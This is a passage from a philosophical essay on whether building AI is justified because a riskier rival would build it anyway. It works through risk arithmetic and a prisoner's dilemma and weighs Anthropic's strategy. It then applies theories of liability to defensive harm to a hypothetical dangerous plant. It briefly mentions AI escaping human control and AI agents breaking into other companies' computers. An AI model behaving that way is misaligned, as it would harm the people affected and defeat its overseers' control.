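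Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he thinks developers can make the risks very small by making the right choices, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He says Anthropic's founders aimed to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. They hoped competitors would copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Unlike Carlsmith, he also counts AI's benefits as a reason to build it. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that not building AI would deprive people of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

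In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society, with the caveat that its effect on the speed of the whole industry was difficult to analyse. The company judged the risks from its own models to be low, and expected its argument about the benefits of staying at the forefront to become "more load-bearing" if those risks rose. It would then rely more on the argument as the potential harm from a mistake grew.

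In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public protest against this position. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of such AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include the moral philosophers Peter Railton, Niko Kolodny and Jeff McMahan, who devised the example of the firefighter's net. The three-sentence statement does not discuss what would happen if Anthropic stopped. Carlsmith could reply that a company can consistently fear a race and take part in it, provided that taking part makes the outcome better.

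### When a safer builder lowers the risk

Suppose company A's system would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and its rival's 15%. If A stays out, the risk is 15%. If A builds and the rival gives up, the risk falls to 10%. But if both build, and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, so the risk rises to 23.5%.

Let *p* be the chance that A displaces its rival. If A enters, the total risk is 10% × *p* + 23.5% × (1 − *p*), which is below 15% only if *p* is greater than about 63%. So to justify building, A must be both safer than its rival and quite likely to make that rival stop.

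The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if both build | Chance of displacing the rival that A needs |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 23.5% | more than 63% |
| A's own risk is really 14% | 26.9% | more than 92% |
| Competition from A raises the rival's risk to 20% | 28% | more than 72% |
| Both systems would fail in the same circumstances | 15% | anything above zero |
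| A's example cuts the rival's risk to 5% | 14.5% | none |

A small error in A's assessment of itself can therefore defeat its case. The fourth row is more favorable to A, because a second builder adds little danger if one unsolved technical problem would make either system deadly. In the last row, which represents a successful race to the top, A can lower the total risk without displacing anyone, but only if it cuts the rival's risk by nearly two thirds, to below about 5.6%.

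Adding a third company that also carries a 15% risk and will build whatever happens doesn't change the 63% threshold, but it reduces how much A can lower the total risk. If A displaced one of its two rivals, the total would fall from about 28% to 23.5%.

### What the companies' record shows

AI companies have rarely displaced one another so far. OpenAI did not stop Google, and Anthropic did not stop OpenAI. In 2026 all three were still building more capable models, as was xAI. A company might still hope to be far enough ahead at the end of the race to make a difference. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for research.

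It is easier to investigate whether some builders are safer than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on their safety practices, supports the claim that they differ. It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. But xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition, and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, so a company that starts out as the safer builder may not remain so. The grades measure precautions, and nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of catastrophe.

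Anthropic's effect on its competitors is the most disputed part of the calculation. Amodei describes how recruiting might have improved them. When recruits accept a job because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. According to CA23, too, Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company has significantly accelerated the race. Zarkesh says it did this by advancing the technology, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who learned from its models' outputs.

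Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, so the two disagree about the balance. Another former researcher, Jacob Coxon, worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reports that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but even they cannot observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic.

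The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes how competition could make all companies less careful. Companies loosen their safety commitments to avoid falling behind, which speeds up development and gives all of them a reason to loosen further. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. If fear of careless rivals leads the safer builder to drop its precautions, the gap between 10% and 15% may close before any builder has displaced another.

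Companies do sometimes delay or withhold models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2. But its staff were already using Model 2 heavily to write code and generate data, so a model withheld from the public can still speed up work on the next one.

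Better evidence could narrow these disagreements. Independent evaluators could run the same tests inside every company to assess how much the companies' risks differ and whether those risks have the same causes. Internal documents, which courts can sometimes make public, might show that a company shortened its testing because a competitor was about to release something, or that it adopted a safeguard because a competitor had one. Such documents could also help check Amodei's claim about recruits. The chance of displacement will remain the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what a rival would do in a situation that has never arisen.

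### Whether a favourable sum is enough

Suppose A has an 80% chance of displacing its rival. The total risk is then 12.7%, lower than the 15% people would face without A. Someone who judges acts only by their expected outcomes would say A should build, unless it had a better option. Others would say A may not do wrong merely because somebody else would do something worse.

Bernard Williams gave a well-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist with a family, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with much more zeal. Williams objected to the idea that George should obviously accept, though he did not say that George must refuse. He argued that this idea treats George's convictions as just one more item to weigh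 and ignores the special responsibility each of us has for what we ourselves do.

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he discussed a scientist who defends working on such weapons by saying that somebody else would do it. Glover saw that the same defence could excuse a hired assassin or torturer, since somebody will take those jobs too. But he was suspicious of people who keep their own hands clean when others suffer as a result, and he preferred to ask whether the act really makes no difference. Refusing may encourage other people to refuse, for example, and accepting may make the work seem respectable.

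Glover also showed that contributions too small to notice can add up to a large harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice what any single bandit has taken, but all the bowls end up empty. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm. This is a good answer to an investor or engineer who says that her part in the race is too small to matter. It doesn't answer A, which says that its rival would have caused all of the harm anyway.

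Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes closer to answering A. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit thought that both act wrongly, because together they make the man worse off than if neither had fired. Similarly, A and its rival together expose everyone to a 23.5% risk that nobody would face if both held back. Each may also sincerely believe that it is the safer of the two, in which case both could use the same excuse to join the race.

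Unlike the gunmen, A can point out that if it displaces its rival, everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe falls from 15% to 10%. The people in danger would surely choose the safer builder, so it seems odd to protect their rights by leaving them with the more dangerous one. A contractualist who looks only at prospects would have trouble finding anyone with a complaint, provided A could not control the rival's plans.

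The people in danger would prefer A to its rival, but they might prefer even more strongly that neither built anything. Their preference for A is not consent, just as a shopkeeper who would rather be robbed by a calm thief than by a nervous one with a gun has not agreed to be robbed. Their preference is still a strong reason for A to build if the rival will otherwise go ahead and A can displace it. But it gives A no reason to treat the rival's plans as settled, especially if A could help to change them.

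### Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better for itself by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The AI race can have this structure. Suppose that each company scores a catastrophe at 0 and a future without one at 100. If there is no catastrophe, a company that built alone gets a further 40 points in profit and influence, and if both built, each gets a further 20. With the risks from the earlier example, their expected scores are as follows:

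| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | A 92, rival 92 | A 126, rival 90 |
| A holds back | A 85, rival 119 | A 100, rival 100 |

Both companies will build, and each will expect 92 points when it could have had 100. A law could change this by imposing a penalty worth more than 26 points on any company that built. Holding back would then be better for each company, whatever the other did.

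The extra points for building create the dilemma. If A cared only about avoiding catastrophe, it would score 76.5 when both built and 85 when only the rival did. It would therefore hold back even if the rival were certain to build, unless it had a good chance of displacing the rival or making the rival much safer. So a company that says the race forces it to build is either confident that it can displace the rival or make it much safer, or attracted by the prize.

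Some philosophers think that a person in a prisoner's dilemma should act as she would want everyone who reasons like her to act, which might mean that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion because some competitors say, in effect, that they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their decisions do not follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic could not get them to stop by stopping itself. This is a good reply to the claim that one company's restraint would produce everyone's. But a rival's refusal to stop does not by itself give A a reason to build, as the scores of 76.5 and 85 show.

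It is also uncertain which rivals would refuse a pact. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, with government support, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Praise commits them to little, but OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text. Leading developers usually keep such figures secret, and the figures could help them agree on a common pace. Zarkesh considers this a real gesture of good faith, but notes that OpenAI may expect a limit based on those figures to suit it.

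Zarkesh also thinks that a company that justifies itself by saying its rivals can't be trusted has a motive to keep distrusting them. If Anthropic's staff judged OpenAI more charitably, they would find it harder to defend their own speed. The replaceability argument can therefore bias the people who use it about whether their rivals are trustworthy, which the argument depends on. Karpf objects more generally to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it.

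### Working for a company that perhaps should not exist

An engineer can ask the same questions about her own job. Carlsmith's starting assumption is that an employee strengthens whatever her employer is doing, so working for a harmful company is normally harmful. But a particular person's work may reduce the harm instead. Suppose both companies in the example are building, and a safety researcher could reduce A's risk from 10% to 8%. The total risk would fall from 23.5% to 21.8%. Her work would make people safer, even if they would have been safer still had A never existed.

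Carlsmith believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on this. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do safety work at companies he considers worse. He doesn't offer a full argument for this intuition. Someone who thinks the whole enterprise wrongs the public could object that safety staff also make it respectable or help it sell its products.

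An engineer who makes the models more capable has a weaker defence in saying that the company would otherwise hire the next applicant. She presumably got the job because she is better than that applicant, and if so, she speeds up the race by the difference between them. If she is no better, her refusal would achieve little directly, and she would be in George's position, except that her replacement might be no more zealous than she is.

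People who take these jobs also risk distorting their own judgement. Carlsmith worried that he would absorb his colleagues' opinions and that shares in the company would give him a financial interest in its moving fast, since leaving the race could cost shareholders a great deal. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and keep the question under review, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his own and his family's security and freedom. He also arranged to be able to publish his views on AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. These precautions may not be enough. Zarkesh recalls questioning Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but recognising the full extent of the self-serving reasoning only after leaving.

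### What a developer who relies on the argument owes

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he is unsure whether expecting to be safer than the competition can make it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. He is confident that anyone who builds it for that reason has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

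The most obvious way is to support binding limits on every developer, including oneself. A company that builds only because others would has no reason to oppose a limit that would stop the others. If it opposes one, it must either think the limit would not work or have another reason to build. Amodei calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes it can be built safely. His position is consistent, but he cannot defend it only by pointing to what others would do. He also has to show that the benefits justify the danger to people who never agreed to it, and Carlsmith rejects that claim.

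He does support some limits. In November 2026 he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside each company, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic had already begun to work with such evaluators. But a month earlier, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress had leaked. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the draft left out some things the company would eventually like to see in law, and that the ideas about pacing were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that this one would be unacceptable even as a compromise. The text Anthropic sends to legislators is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its chief executive's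 essays.

A developer should also say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. OpenAI was a little more specific in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left the details to later agreements.

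If every leading company made a promise like this and let outsiders decide when it applied, the less careful companies would stop building and leave the work to the safest one. A safer company would then be much more likely to displace a more dangerous one than it is now. Without such promises, a company that says it is replacing a more dangerous rival should be able to name the rival and explain why that rival would stop.

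## When imposing a risk makes someone liable to defensive action

A company that joins a dangerous race in good faith may still cause a disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether its good faith would keep it from being liable to defensive harm by the people it endangers. Someone who is liable to such harm has lost their right against it. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes liability from desert. If a person deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make her suffer even when nobody needs protection. Liability gives no such reason, so it could not justify attacking a retired minister if the attack would protect nobody.

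### The driver and the homeowner

A woman who maintains her car well and always drives carefully is driving to the cinema. Through no fault of hers, the car veers towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by throwing a grenade that will kill her. In a second case, a man comes home at nine, as he does every evening, and reaches for the light switch in his hall. By an extraordinary coincidence, flipping the switch will cause a lightning flash in the house next door and kill his neighbour, who can prevent this only by killing him first.

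Neither the driver nor the homeowner is to blame, but on the responsibility account, which McMahan and Michael Otsuka defend, only the driver is liable. On this account, people are liable for an unjustified threat if they were of sound mind, were in control of their actions and could have foreseen that those actions might lead to that kind of harm. The driver knew that even careful driving occasionally kills someone, whereas the homeowner had no reason to think that turning on a light could hurt anybody.

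McMahan admits that this difference is fairly slight, since the pedestrian could also have prevented the tragedy by staying at home. But one of them must bear the whole loss, and McMahan thinks it fairer that it fall on the person who set a heavy vehicle in motion for her own purposes. If they could divide the harm so that both were injured but neither died, the pedestrian might have to accept his share.

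In *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, Otsuka (2013) compares people like the driver to gamblers. An investor whose shares fall has less reason to complain of bad luck than someone hit by a meteorite, because the investor chose to take the risk. Otsuka also imagines that the driver has been thrown from the car and only a small child remains inside. The pedestrian would then have less justification for throwing the grenade, and this difference would be hard to explain if the driver were no more liable than the child.

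The plant's operator in the earlier example, which relied on a careful study that missed a flaw in the steel, is in the same position as the driver, so the responsibility account would make it liable if the plant were about to explode. Good intentions would not protect it, since McMahan can find no principled distinction between an ambulance driver who loses control of the vehicle and someone who does so while driving to the cinema. Likewise, a developer could not escape liability merely because it hoped its model would cure diseases.

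He does exempt people whose acts are justified in light of all the facts. His example is a pilot in a just war who bombs a military site, knowing the explosion will kill civilians across the border. If the bombing is justified, the pilot is not liable. The civilians may still shoot him down to save themselves, because he would be wronging them, but he may also defend himself, and outsiders must stay neutral. Suppose the plant's electricity kept 500 people alive each year while its emissions killed 100, and that this justified running it, which Foot would deny. By the same reasoning, the residents could fight the staff, the staff could fight back, and everyone else would have to stay neutral. This seems a poor way to settle such a dispute, and it would leave little room for courts or the police.

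### Which risks are foreseeable

Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, finds it surprisingly hard to say what the driver could foresee that the homeowner could not. Neither could foresee the harm if "foreseeable" means that it would come as no surprise, and both could if it means only that they could have imagined it.

A numerical threshold does not solve this problem. Suppose an activity counts as risky if an hour of it has more than a one in a million chance of seriously hurting someone. An experienced owner who walks a gentle dog cannot tell whether her walk exceeds that threshold. There may be no correct answer, because the probability depends on whether we compare her with all dog walkers, experienced ones, or those who were out in a particular year.

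Burri proposes that an activity foreseeably imposes a risk if people may do it only when they take certain precautions. Drivers have to maintain their brakes and watch the road, but nobody has to take precautions before turning on a light. On this view, people are responsible for a harm only if it also comes from a danger that the precautions are meant to prevent. A driver is therefore not responsible if the sound of the passing car gives a man on his porch a heart attack.

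By this test, running a reactor foreseeably imposes a risk, however unlikely an accident is. A developer whose AI agents break into another company's computers could not compare itself to the homeowner either, because containing the agents is one of the precautions it must take. But it could make that comparison if its model harmed people in a way nobody had reason to suspect.

### Why responsibility may not be enough

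Burri helps the responsibility account separate the two cases, but she rejects its explanation of why the driver is liable. The account's defenders rely on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck but not through their own choices. Burri argues that this view supports the driver's liability only under conditions that rarely hold.

Suppose the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. She dislikes driving because it endangers others, but without it she would rarely leave the house. The pedestrian loves walking and has never needed a car. The driver chose to take a risk, but only because her other options were much worse than his. Luck egalitarians hold people responsible for the results of their choices only when everyone has had equally good options, so they cannot conclude from her choice alone that she should bear the harm.

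The argument also fails in a town where all the residents drive equally often. The pedestrian has then taken the same risk as the driver, and they differ only in whose car went out of control. If that difference is enough to make the driver liable, the homeowner should be liable too, because his switch happened to be the dangerous one.

Even if people had equal options and made different choices, someone would still have to decide what consequences each choice should carry. One society could make drivers bear every loss that driving causes. Another could leave the losses from careful driving with whoever suffers them, which would make walking slightly less attractive. If everyone knew the rule in advance and could reasonably avoid the risk, both societies would be holding people responsible for their choices. We would need some other reason to prefer the first rule, such as its effect on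 the general welfare.

Burri's argument is weaker when applied to the plant's executives than to ordinary drivers. The executives impose a risk on residents who impose nothing similar on them, and most of them could have had well-paid jobs elsewhere. If a statute had announced that operators must bear all the losses they cause, the executives could not claim ignorance of the rule. The argument is much stronger for a labourer in a poor town where the plant is the only large employer. The responsibility account treats her decision to work there as a gamble, although her children might otherwise have gone hungry.

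Burri thinks liability to defensive harm should not depend so heavily on how just a society is, and concludes that it probably rests on culpability. A culpable person did something she could have known she should not do, so she has little ground for complaint in any society.

Burri (2021), in *Defensive Liability*, argues that liability exists because people may enforce their rights, not because it distributes harm fairly. If the pedestrian were 85 and had enjoyed every advantage, while the driver was 30 and had only begun to escape a deprived childhood, it might be fairer for the pedestrian to die. But this has no bearing on whether the driver has lost her right not to be killed. Burri acknowledges that the responsibility account could also be defended by appeal to the enforcement of rights, so her argument removes the account's usual support without refuting it.

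### Fault and respect

*Culpable Aggression* (Ferzan 2012) gives one version of the culpability account. The aggressor must intend to kill purposely, knowingly or recklessly, without justification or excuse, and killing the aggressor must be necessary to prevent the death. Force is also permissible against someone who culpably leads a defender to believe these conditions hold, as a robber with an unloaded gun might.

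Ferzan does not include negligence among the grounds for liability. On this view, an executive who knows that a valve is cracked and keeps the plant running could be liable, but one who forgot to order a necessary inspection could not. Many industrial accidents begin with something nobody checked, so the view would excuse many people. It might also tempt companies to avoid studying their own risks, though an executive who suspects a danger and decides not to investigate is close to reckless. Tadros, in *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, agrees with Ferzan that negligence is not enough to make someone liable to be killed, but thinks it may still make them liable to a lesser harm.

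A culpability theorist can still allow the pedestrian to fight back. Jonathan Quong, who also denies that the driver is liable, thinks that each of them has a personal permission to defend their own life, even by killing the other. Whether the driver is liable matters mainly for what other people may do. If only the driver is liable, outsiders who intervene should side with the pedestrian, but if neither is liable, they have no such reason to. Residents seldom have the means to stop a large company without outside help, so they have much more to gain from showing that its executives are at fault than the pedestrian has from showing that the driver is.

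In *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020), Quong argues that people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights that they have. A case that Otsuka devised to support the responsibility account illustrates this. A foreign dignitary is used to threats on her life. You hold out your hand to greet her, a prankster projects the image of a pistol onto it, and she draws a gun to shoot you. She is blameless, but shooting you would be permissible only if you had lost your right to life by attacking her. Quong agrees with Otsuka that she is liable. The driver, however, does not treat others as if they lacked rights, because careful driving benefits nearly everyone enough to justify its small risks.

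Much then depends on how an operator could justify its plant. If the residents share fairly in the benefits, the people who run the plant resemble the driver. If all the profits go abroad and the operator can defend the danger only by acting as if the residents had no claim against it, the people who run the plant resemble the dignitary, but with less excuse because nobody has tricked them.

### A plant that will never fail

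The pedestrian throws his grenade when the car is already heading towards him. The residents in version B cannot wait until an accident is under way, because a single accident would kill the whole city, but before then nobody can tell whether the plant is a danger.

Suppose 2,000 cities each have a version B plant for fifty years. On average, one plant will destroy its city and the rest will hurt nobody. All the operators took the same risk on the same evidence. But McMahan defines liability as responsibility for a threat of unjust harm, and a plant that will never fail poses no such threat. So the operators in nearly all the cities would not be liable, although nobody could know at the time which operators these were.

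Derek Parfit distinguished fact-relative from evidence-relative permissibility. An act is permissible in the fact-relative sense if it would be permissible for someone who knew all the relevant facts, and in the evidence-relative sense if it would be permissible were things as the available evidence suggests. McMahan gives the example of a villain who aims a gun at you and begins to squeeze the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is empty. If you kill him, you act reasonably on your evidence, but someone who knew the facts would see that you had no need to.

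Residents who injure a guard while closing a plant could be in the same position. Even if the evidence supported what they did, the guard might not have lost any rights, and people normally owe compensation for harming someone who was not liable. You can check whether the gun was loaded by opening the chamber, but once the residents have closed the plant, nobody can discover whether it would have failed.

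McMahan suspects that a villain with an empty gun is still liable, because he is culpably trying to kill you. If so, a reckless operator might be liable whether or not its plant would have exploded, and a careful one would not be. But McMahan cannot say where liability stops once it no longer requires an actual threat. It might extend to someone who would kill if he could, or who plans to kill next year. In a reply to Ferzan, McMahan notes that on her view a defender's reasonable but mistaken belief that someone is culpable is not enough, so residents who wrongly thought that an executive had hidden a safety report could not rely on that belief.

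Alternatively, the residents could say that the risk already infringes their rights, so they may resist all 2,000 operators. Bowen's *In defense of no one* (2025) points out that Thomson, Quong and Helen Frowe all make liability depend on a threat to somebody's rights. On accounts like theirs, the answer for version B therefore depends on whether people have a right against risk itself, which Thomson doubted. Even if people have that right, each resident would be defending herself against a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death, which could justify far less defensive action than a car coming straight at her would.

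Version A avoids most of this difficulty because the emissions actually kill people every year. Residents whom the emissions would never have harmed could defend the others.

### One ten-thousandth of the danger

Suppose 10,000 employees contribute equally to the deaths in version A. Each accounts for 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.4 over a forty-year career, which is substantial. If a life is worth $10 million, as in the plant's accounts, each employee does $100,000 of harm a year.

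No real company divides its work so evenly. If ten executives were responsible for half the danger, each would account for five deaths a year, and each of the other employees for about 0.005. Even this calculation assumes that we can measure each person's contribution. A clerk whom the company could easily replace may make no difference by herself, although the plant could not run without clerks.

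McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree. The less responsible a person is, the less harm others may do to her without wronging her. The driver had to bear the whole harm because she and the pedestrian could not share a death, but people can share the cost of making a plant safe. If the employees paid equally for the $50 million filter, which would prevent 90 of the deaths, each would pay $5,000 a year and prevent 0.009 deaths, a benefit worth $90,000. A small share of responsibility could therefore justify imposing a sizeable financial loss, but it could hardly justify killing a clerk, even if her death would somehow stop the emissions.

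How directly someone contributes also matters. McMahan imagines an official who writes bad legal arguments that allow interrogators to torture suspects. The official never touches anyone but is liable because the arguments helped bring about the torture. A scientist who writes a misleading safety report for the plant would be in much the same position. Tadros describes a man who causes an accident while reversing out of his drive to buy eggs. His wife had asked him to get them for a television cook's recipe. The cook contributed to the accident but owes the victim's family almost nothing. Payroll clerks are closer to the cook than to the official. Neither philosopher has a general theory of when a cause is too remote, so the cases in between remain uncertain.

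Some employees may contribute nothing, such as an engineer who designs a part that the plant never uses. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Christie uses a firing squad to argue that such people can still be liable. Six riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only two of the rifles hold real bullets, and none of the riflemen knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and if he wounds any of the six, the others will flee. If only people who contribute to a threat can be liable, the four riflemen with blanks are bystanders, so the prisoner would have to let himself die if they were the only ones he could hit.

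McMahan and Otsuka could say that all six gambled and only two lost. Christie replies that the riflemen knew they might kill the prisoner, but not that killing him was what would make them lose their rights. We could equally say that each man gambled on becoming the prisoner's only means of escape, and a man with a blank could lose that gamble too. The comparison with gambling therefore assumes what it is supposed to prove.

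His argument is convincing about the riflemen, who knew they were taking part in an unjust killing. It does not carry over easily to an engineer who trusts a competent safety study. If we dropped the requirement of a causal contribution but kept the responsibility account's low standard of foreseeability, careful drivers might become liable for an accident they had nothing to do with. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, also rejects the causal requirement, but argues that requiring culpability can limit liability. This would protect most of the plant's staff from liability, but not those who helped conceal a known danger.

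### People who let it happen

A regulator who does not act against a polluting plant contributes nothing to its emissions. Christie describes a similar omission, in which a senior officer watches a junior one prepare to execute a prisoner of war unlawfully. The senior officer could stop the killing with a word but culpably says nothing. Christie thinks the prisoner may shoot the senior officer if doing so would distract the others long enough for the prisoner to escape. Seth Lazar would count the officer's silence as a cause of the death because it breaches a duty. Christie replies that the breach of duty then explains everything, so calling the silence a cause adds nothing.

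He also supposes that an even more senior officer would have reversed any order to stop. The silence then makes no difference to the outcome, but it seems odd that one officer's readiness to do wrong should protect another. Similarly, an inspector could not excuse herself by saying that the minister would have overruled her. Companies offer the same kind of excuse when they say that a rival would build the technology anyway. But there would be no defensive reason to harm the inspector if doing so would not help to stop the plant.

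Tadros bases liability on duties to bear burdens. If you have a duty that others may enforce, they do not wrong you by forcing you to fulfil it, even if doing so hurts you. In his example, Veronica and Wilma independently write to a hit man, asking him to kill Dan. Wilma's letter gets lost, and the hit man acts on Veronica's. If Dan can survive only by forcing Irene, a stranger nearby, to step in and suffer a small injury, Tadros thinks he may do so without wronging her, because she has a duty to save a life when the burden on her is small. Dan should ask her first and intend to compensate her if he can.

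Wilma has to accept more harm than Irene because she tried to have Dan killed, and Veronica has to accept more than Wilma because she set the killer on him. Christie doubts the comparison between Veronica and Wilma, but he and Tadros both think Wilma is more liable than an innocent bystander. A regulator who culpably refuses to order the filter has to accept more harm than Irene but less than Veronica, because her office gives her a stronger duty than a stranger's but she did not create the danger. On this view, the city could also make the residents pay for the filter if the operator could not afford it, since each would pay very little.

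Oliver agrees that duties and liabilities tend to go together but denies that one explains the other. He thinks they often match in strength because the same moral considerations justify both. This makes little practical difference for the regulator, because her failure to act is evidence of liability either way.

Tadros also takes a less extreme view of the careful driver than McMahan does. He thinks she is liable to some harm but not to death. Killing her may still be justified, but partly because saving the pedestrian is important enough to override the driver's remaining rights. If the same is true of a careful operator, it could be liable to lose a great deal of money without its executives being liable to be killed.

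### Firms, executives, staff and regulators

The accounts imply roughly the following answers for the plant. These answers assume that running the plant is in fact unjustified and that action against the person or firm would reduce the danger.

| | Responsibility | Culpability | Quong | Tadros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Liable even if careful | Liable if it, or those who run it, knowingly or recklessly endangered people | Liable if its case for the plant ignores residents' rights | Must bear heavy costs because it causes the danger |
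| Executives | Liable, and more so if at fault | Liable if they knew of the danger and had no excuse | Liable if their decisions treat residents as having no claim | Must bear more if they are at fault |
| Ordinary staff | Slightly liable if they help to create the danger | Rarely liable, unless they help to hide or ignore it | Rarely liable if they reasonably trust the firm's justification | Must bear modest costs |
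| Regulators | Liable for waiving a safeguard, but probably not for inaction | Liable for culpable inaction only if liability needs no causal contribution | Unclear for inaction | Liable for inaction, because they have a duty to protect people |

A firm can lose money, property or its licence, but it cannot be killed or wounded. Steel argues in *Defensive and Remedial Liability* that people become liable to defensive force for the same, or nearly the same, reasons that they become liable to remedies in court. A householder may cut back a neighbour's overhanging branches, even though this would normally count as damaging the neighbour's property. A court may make an attacker pay for treatment that stops his victim's injured leg from developing arthritis. Both measures prevent further harm by imposing a loss on the person responsible for it.

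On this view, the judge is like a passer-by who comes to a victim's aid, and acts partly on the victim's behalf. Liability permits only necessary and proportionate measures, most of which involve no force. Steel points out that you may not kill an attacker to save your finger, but you may make him pay compensation for it afterwards. Even lesser force can be wrong if another remedy will soon be available. If a thief runs off with your watch, and in ten minutes you can press a button to make it fly back to you, you may not break his arm to recover it now.

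In version A, the residents can ask a court for compensation, or for an order to fit the filter or close the plant. In version B, a court would have to act before any accident, by ordering inspections, repairs or closure. It might not need to decide who was at fault. If the operator never had a right to impose the risk, an order to stop takes away nothing it was entitled to.

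## Whether resistance is necessary, proportionate and likely to work

Even when an operator has no right to endanger a city, the residents may not do whatever they like to stop it. Most philosophers who accept a right of self-defence hold that defensive harm is permissible only if it is proportionate to the harm it averts and nothing less harmful would protect the victims about as well. Whether a march or a blockade meets these conditions depends partly on what it would achieve, which social scientists have tried to measure.

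### Harm to the liable and harm to everyone else

McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, explains proportionality, which lawyers often confuse with necessity, by imagining that someone is about to pinch you viciously and you can stop him only by killing him. Killing him would be necessary, since nothing else would stop him, but it would not be proportionate, so you have to put up with the pinch. We judge necessity by comparing a defensive act with other ways of averting the same harm, and proportionality by comparing it with doing nothing. Someone whose plan is proportionate but unnecessary can still defend herself by another means, while someone whose plan is necessary but disproportionate must suffer the harm.

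McMahan also distinguishes narrow from wide proportionality. Narrow proportionality limits what a defender may do to people who are liable. An executive who hides a cracked valve might be liable to lose her job and her savings, but nobody is liable to years of torture. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable at all. They keep their rights, so a defender may harm them only as the lesser evil, when doing so prevents substantially greater harm to others.

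Suppose the residents in version A could shut the plant for a month by blocking its fuel, which would prevent about eight deaths. If the resulting blackout killed seven hospital patients, the blockade would be disproportionate in the wide sense, even though it would prevent more deaths than it caused. If the blockade harmed nobody but the operator, the residents would only have to ask whether the operator was liable to that much harm.

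A measure can be permissible even if it takes more from someone than she is liable to lose. An employee might be liable to pay $5,000 towards the filter that prevents 90 deaths a year, when the only workable scheme takes $6,000 from each employee. Taking the extra $1,000 needs a lesser-evil justification, and preventing 90 deaths a year would easily provide one. McMahan calls this a combined justification. He is unsure whether it would matter if the extra $1,000 came from a stranger. Many people would think it does, just as they think punishing an innocent person is worse than punishing a guilty one too harshly.

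### Necessity when success is uncertain

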